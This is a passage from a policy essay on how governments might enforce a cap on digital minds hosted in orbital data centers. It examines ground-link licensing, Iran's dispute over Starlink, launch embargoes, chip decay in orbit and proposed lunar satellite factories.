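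An ordinary orbital data center still needs a link to the ground, even if its satellites communicate by laser. Starmind's traffic would reach authorized earth stations through Starlink, according to the FCC. That last link uses licensed radio, so any government can decide whether Starmind's traffic lands lawfully on its territory, even if it has no authority over the satellites.

An operator could avoid that step by sending a laser beam directly to the ground. BAKOM notes that engineers have already done this. Clouds block the beam, so a reliable service would need receiving telescopes in several dry places. Each telescope would still stand on some country's land, where officials could find and close it.

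Digital minds need little bandwidth to communicate with Earth. A thousand digital workers, each sending and receiving the equivalent of a phone call at about 10 kilobits a second, would need about 10 megabits a second in total. One household internet connection or portable satellite terminal could carry that. Minds that had no contact with Earth after the upload would need no connection.

### Starlink in Iran

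Iran has tried for more than three years to stop Starlink, which SpaceX made available there in 2022 without the government's authorization. According to Michigan Public (2026), the Iranian parliament made using the service a crime in 2025, but the number of receivers still grew. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell told the station, "There's no wire for the government to cut."

The law favored Iran on this point, because the Radio Regulations require a terminal to have permission from the country in which it transmits. Iran complained to the Radio Regulations Board, the ITU panel that rules on disputed cases. The complaint concerned Norway as well as the United States, because SpaceX had made Starlink's international frequency filings through Norway. In October 2023 the board asked both countries to take "immediate action to disable" the terminals in Iran, de Selding reports in *International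 regulators ask US, Norway to ‘immediately disable’ Starlink service in Iran*.

The board took up the case at eleven meetings in a row between March 2023 and July 2026. ITU's *Provision of Starlink satellite services* records the arguments. Norway relayed SpaceX's view that the company could not practicably check whether each of its terminals worldwide had ended up in a country where it was forbidden. The board answered that Starlink had recently located and disabled more than 2,500 illegal terminals in another area. Norway then said that it would not enforce the board's decisions without an explicit requirement in the rules. The United States objected that the board was exceeding its mandate.

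In March 2026 the board found that Norway was breaking its obligations, but concluded that it had no authority to suspend Starlink's frequencies as a penalty. According to the ITU record, Iran asked again for a suspension at the next meeting, Norway and the United States did not reply, and the board repeated that it lacked the power. It will report the problem to a world conference in 2027. In October Iran summoned the Norwegian envoy, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran summons Norwegian envoy over US weaponization of Starlink for subversion* (2026).

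Iran's domestic measures restricted Starlink more than the board's findings did. Kanchwala reports in *Iran Calls Starlink A ‘Tool Of War’* that using or owning a terminal can bring up to two years in prison and importing one up to five, with a possible death sentence if prosecutors link the offense to espionage. Iran also jammed the service during the protests of January 2026. Forethought reports that more than 80 percent of data packets were lost until SpaceX changed its software, which cut the loss to around 10 percent in some areas. The founder of a monitoring group described the service that month as "patchy, but still there", in Al-Monitor (2026). InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026) reports that an Iranian official later called the operation a complete success.

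SpaceX could have switched off the Iranian terminals on any day of the dispute. Instead, it waived the subscription fee for Iranian users in January, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Offers Free Starlink in Iran as Internet Blackout Persists* (2026). The US government reportedly smuggled in thousands of terminals. Uganda got its illegal terminals switched off in 24 hours, according to a Space Intel Report headline. The technology was the same in both countries, so the outcome depended on what SpaceX and the governments behind it wanted.

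A government might be more embarrassed to shelter a satellite full of miserable minds than to shelter Starlink, because many people outside Iran are glad that its censors failed. A finding against that government might then have more effect. But a country enforcing a population cap would be weaker than Iran in one way. Iran could search rooftops for dishes and jam their signals. If the minds worked for customers in a third country, the enforcing country would have nothing on its own soil to seize or jam.

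### What a launch embargo would do

If an operator ignores orders, the launching states could refuse to launch replacement satellites and let the fleet wear out. Chips fail regularly even on the ground, and in orbit nobody can swap them. Forethought assumes that 9 percent of the remaining chips fail each year, which would leave about half working after seven years. It bases its solar estimates on cheap silicon panels, which it assumes lose 8 percent of their output a year.

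| Years after the last launch | Chips still working | Output of silicon panels | Minds on an original million chips, one per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 92% | 910,000 |
| 3 | 75% | 78% | 754,000 |
| 5 | 62% | 66% | 624,000 |
| 10 | 39% | 43% | 389,000 |
| 15 | 24% | 29% | 243,000 |

It takes more than seven years for half the chips to fail. Weakening solar panels hardly speed this up, because failed chips use no power and the chips fail slightly faster than the panels weaken. Forethought would also make the panels about 50 percent larger than necessary at launch, to guarantee full power after five years. An owner who bought the best space-grade cells would lose less than 2 percent of the power in eight years.

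The failure rate is the least certain number here. Forethought derives it from a cluster of 16,384 H100s on the ground, where Meta recorded 419 hardware failures in 54 days. If each failure had permanently disabled a chip, the yearly rate would be about 17 percent, and only 39 percent of the chips would survive five years. Chips in orbit avoid dust and humidity but are exposed to radiation, and no one has yet run enough AI chips there to know the true rate.

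Altitude affects a satellite's chips and how long it stays in orbit. Below about 600 kilometers, drag from the thin upper atmosphere brings a satellite down within several years unless it has working thrusters. Starlink's thrusters are built for a five-year mission, but a careful operator could make the propellant last longer, for example by flying the satellite edge-on to reduce drag. At 800 kilometers, a dead satellite stays up for centuries.

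Radiation is much worse at 800 kilometers than at 550. Behind ten millimeters of aluminum, a chip absorbs about 150 rad (a unit of radiation dose) a year at 550 kilometers and 1,000 to 2,000 at 800. In Google's tests of one of its AI chips, memory problems began at 2,000 rad, but no permanent faults appeared up to 15,000. Memory problems might therefore start after one or two years at 800 kilometers and after about thirteen at 550. An embargoed owner would have to choose between a higher orbit, where chips degrade faster, and a lower one, where satellites fall sooner, although thicker shielding would reduce the radiation at a modest cost.

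The number of minds need not drop when chips fail. After ten years, the original million minds could share the remaining 389,000 chips by running at 39 percent of their former speed. A mind that once thought a thousand times faster than a human would still think 390 times faster. Or the minds could take turns, each running for about nine hours a day and spending the rest in storage. Under a cap on the number of instances running at once, the count would fall to 389,000 if the minds took turns but stay at one million if they all slowed down. Legislators would have to decide which of these counts as compliance.

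If better software let each chip host 10 percent more minds every year, it would offset the 9 percent of chips lost annually. The owner could upload the software by laser.

An owner who expected an embargo could also stockpile chips in orbit. To have a million still working after ten years, the owner would need to launch about 2.6 million beforehand, or fewer if spares last longer while switched off.

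The decay would be harder on large emulations. If one mind needed 1,250 chips for its memory, about two of them would fail every week in the first year, and the mind would have to keep moving its contents onto spares or slower storage. A mind on a single-chip satellite would stop all at once when its chip failed. It has a 62 percent chance of still running after five years, assuming nothing else on the satellite breaks.

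A launch embargo is much better at stopping a fleet from growing than at shrinking it. The FCC's schedule would eventually require SpaceX to add 250,000 Starmind satellites a year, and refusing to launch them would stop that growth the same day. If governments waited until the fleet was twice its permitted size, they would need more than seven years of embargo to bring it back to the limit, and the embargo would also hurt the company's lawful customers during that time.

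### Factories on the Moon

An embargo depends on replacements having to come from Earth, and SpaceX plans to change that. Its regulatory filings describe "factories to produce large-scale AI compute satellites" on the Moon, according to The Next Web's *‘I know this sounds totally nuts’*. Robots would extract aluminum, titanium and silicon from the lunar soil, and an electromagnetic launcher, which SpaceX calls a mass driver, would throw finished satellites into space without rockets. Gerut (2026), in *‘Pure insanity’*, cites an estimate that lifting material off the Moon takes about 20 times less energy than lifting it off Earth. That fits the difference in escape velocity, which is 2.4 kilometers a second on the Moon and 11.2 on Earth, because the energy needed rises with the square of the speed.

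SpaceQ reports that SpaceX wants to make the heavy parts, solar panels and radiators, on the Moon, while the chips would "initially" still come from Earth. Launch licensing would then control a smaller and more valuable cargo. If only the chip and its mounting had to leave Earth, at perhaps 3 kilograms instead of Forethought's figure of 41 for a whole satellite, then 100 tonnes of cargo could hold 33,000 chips instead of about 2,500. Reviewers could no longer identify a computing satellite by its solar panels, but a cargo of processors would still be easy to recognize.

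American launch law defines a launch as sending a vehicle or payload "from Earth", so launching a satellite from the Moon would not require an FAA launch license, even if its chips came from Earth. The Outer Space Treaty would still make the United States responsible for what its companies did there, and Congress could extend the law to cover such launches. Until then, the last review of the chips would take place before they left Earth.

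That review would stop mattering once somebody could make good chips beyond Earth, which is far harder than making panels. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the printing machines needed for the most advanced chips. One machine weighs about 150 tonnes, roughly the full load Forethought estimates for the reusable Starship, and a chip factory also needs ultrapure chemicals and spare parts from hundreds of suppliers. An owner willing to run minds slowly could use older and simpler machines. Reviewers could block the launch of any of this equipment as long as they recognized it and every launching state agreed.

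Licensing could lose its effect earlier if companies stockpiled chips. A million chips at 3 kilograms each would weigh 3,000 tonnes, or 30 cargoes of 100 tonnes. If regulators approved the chips for lawful lunar projects, the owner could store some and install them after the rules changed.

Elon Musk has said that a self-growing lunar city could exist in less than ten years, according to Quartz. But Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying he wants to "live long enough to see" the mass driver, which is a much looser deadline. Ryan Westerdahl, a former SpaceX engineer who now runs a satellite company, told Gerut that Musk is "usually off by a few years". Jim Cantrell, an early SpaceX executive, thinks the lunar plan is feasible but doubts he will live to see it carried out. Most of the people Gerut interviewed work in the space industry or sell shares in it, so their doubts deserve more weight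 than their enthusiasm.

Manufacturing on the Moon would face severe practical obstacles. Lunar dust is sharp and electrically charged, and it clings to solar panels. Nights last two weeks, so factories would need nuclear power or enormous batteries. All missions so far have together brought back less than half a tonne of lunar material, and no one has made a working solar panel on the Moon from such material. Forethought does not expect even Earth orbit to hold a meaningful share of the world's computing before 2030. Legislators could reasonably assume that advanced chips will come from Earth through the 2030s, and probably for some time after.

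The best reason to doubt this forecast is that digital minds could speed up the engineering. Forethought assumes no transformative AI in its timetable, and the skeptics judge by the past pace of human engineers. A society that needed a population cap would already have digital engineers who could work around the clock and perhaps much faster than people. The long lunar night would still be an obstacle, but they might design a chip factory for the Moon in months. A law that capped digital minds could therefore restrict the launch of chip-making machines from the beginning, while no company plans to launch one.
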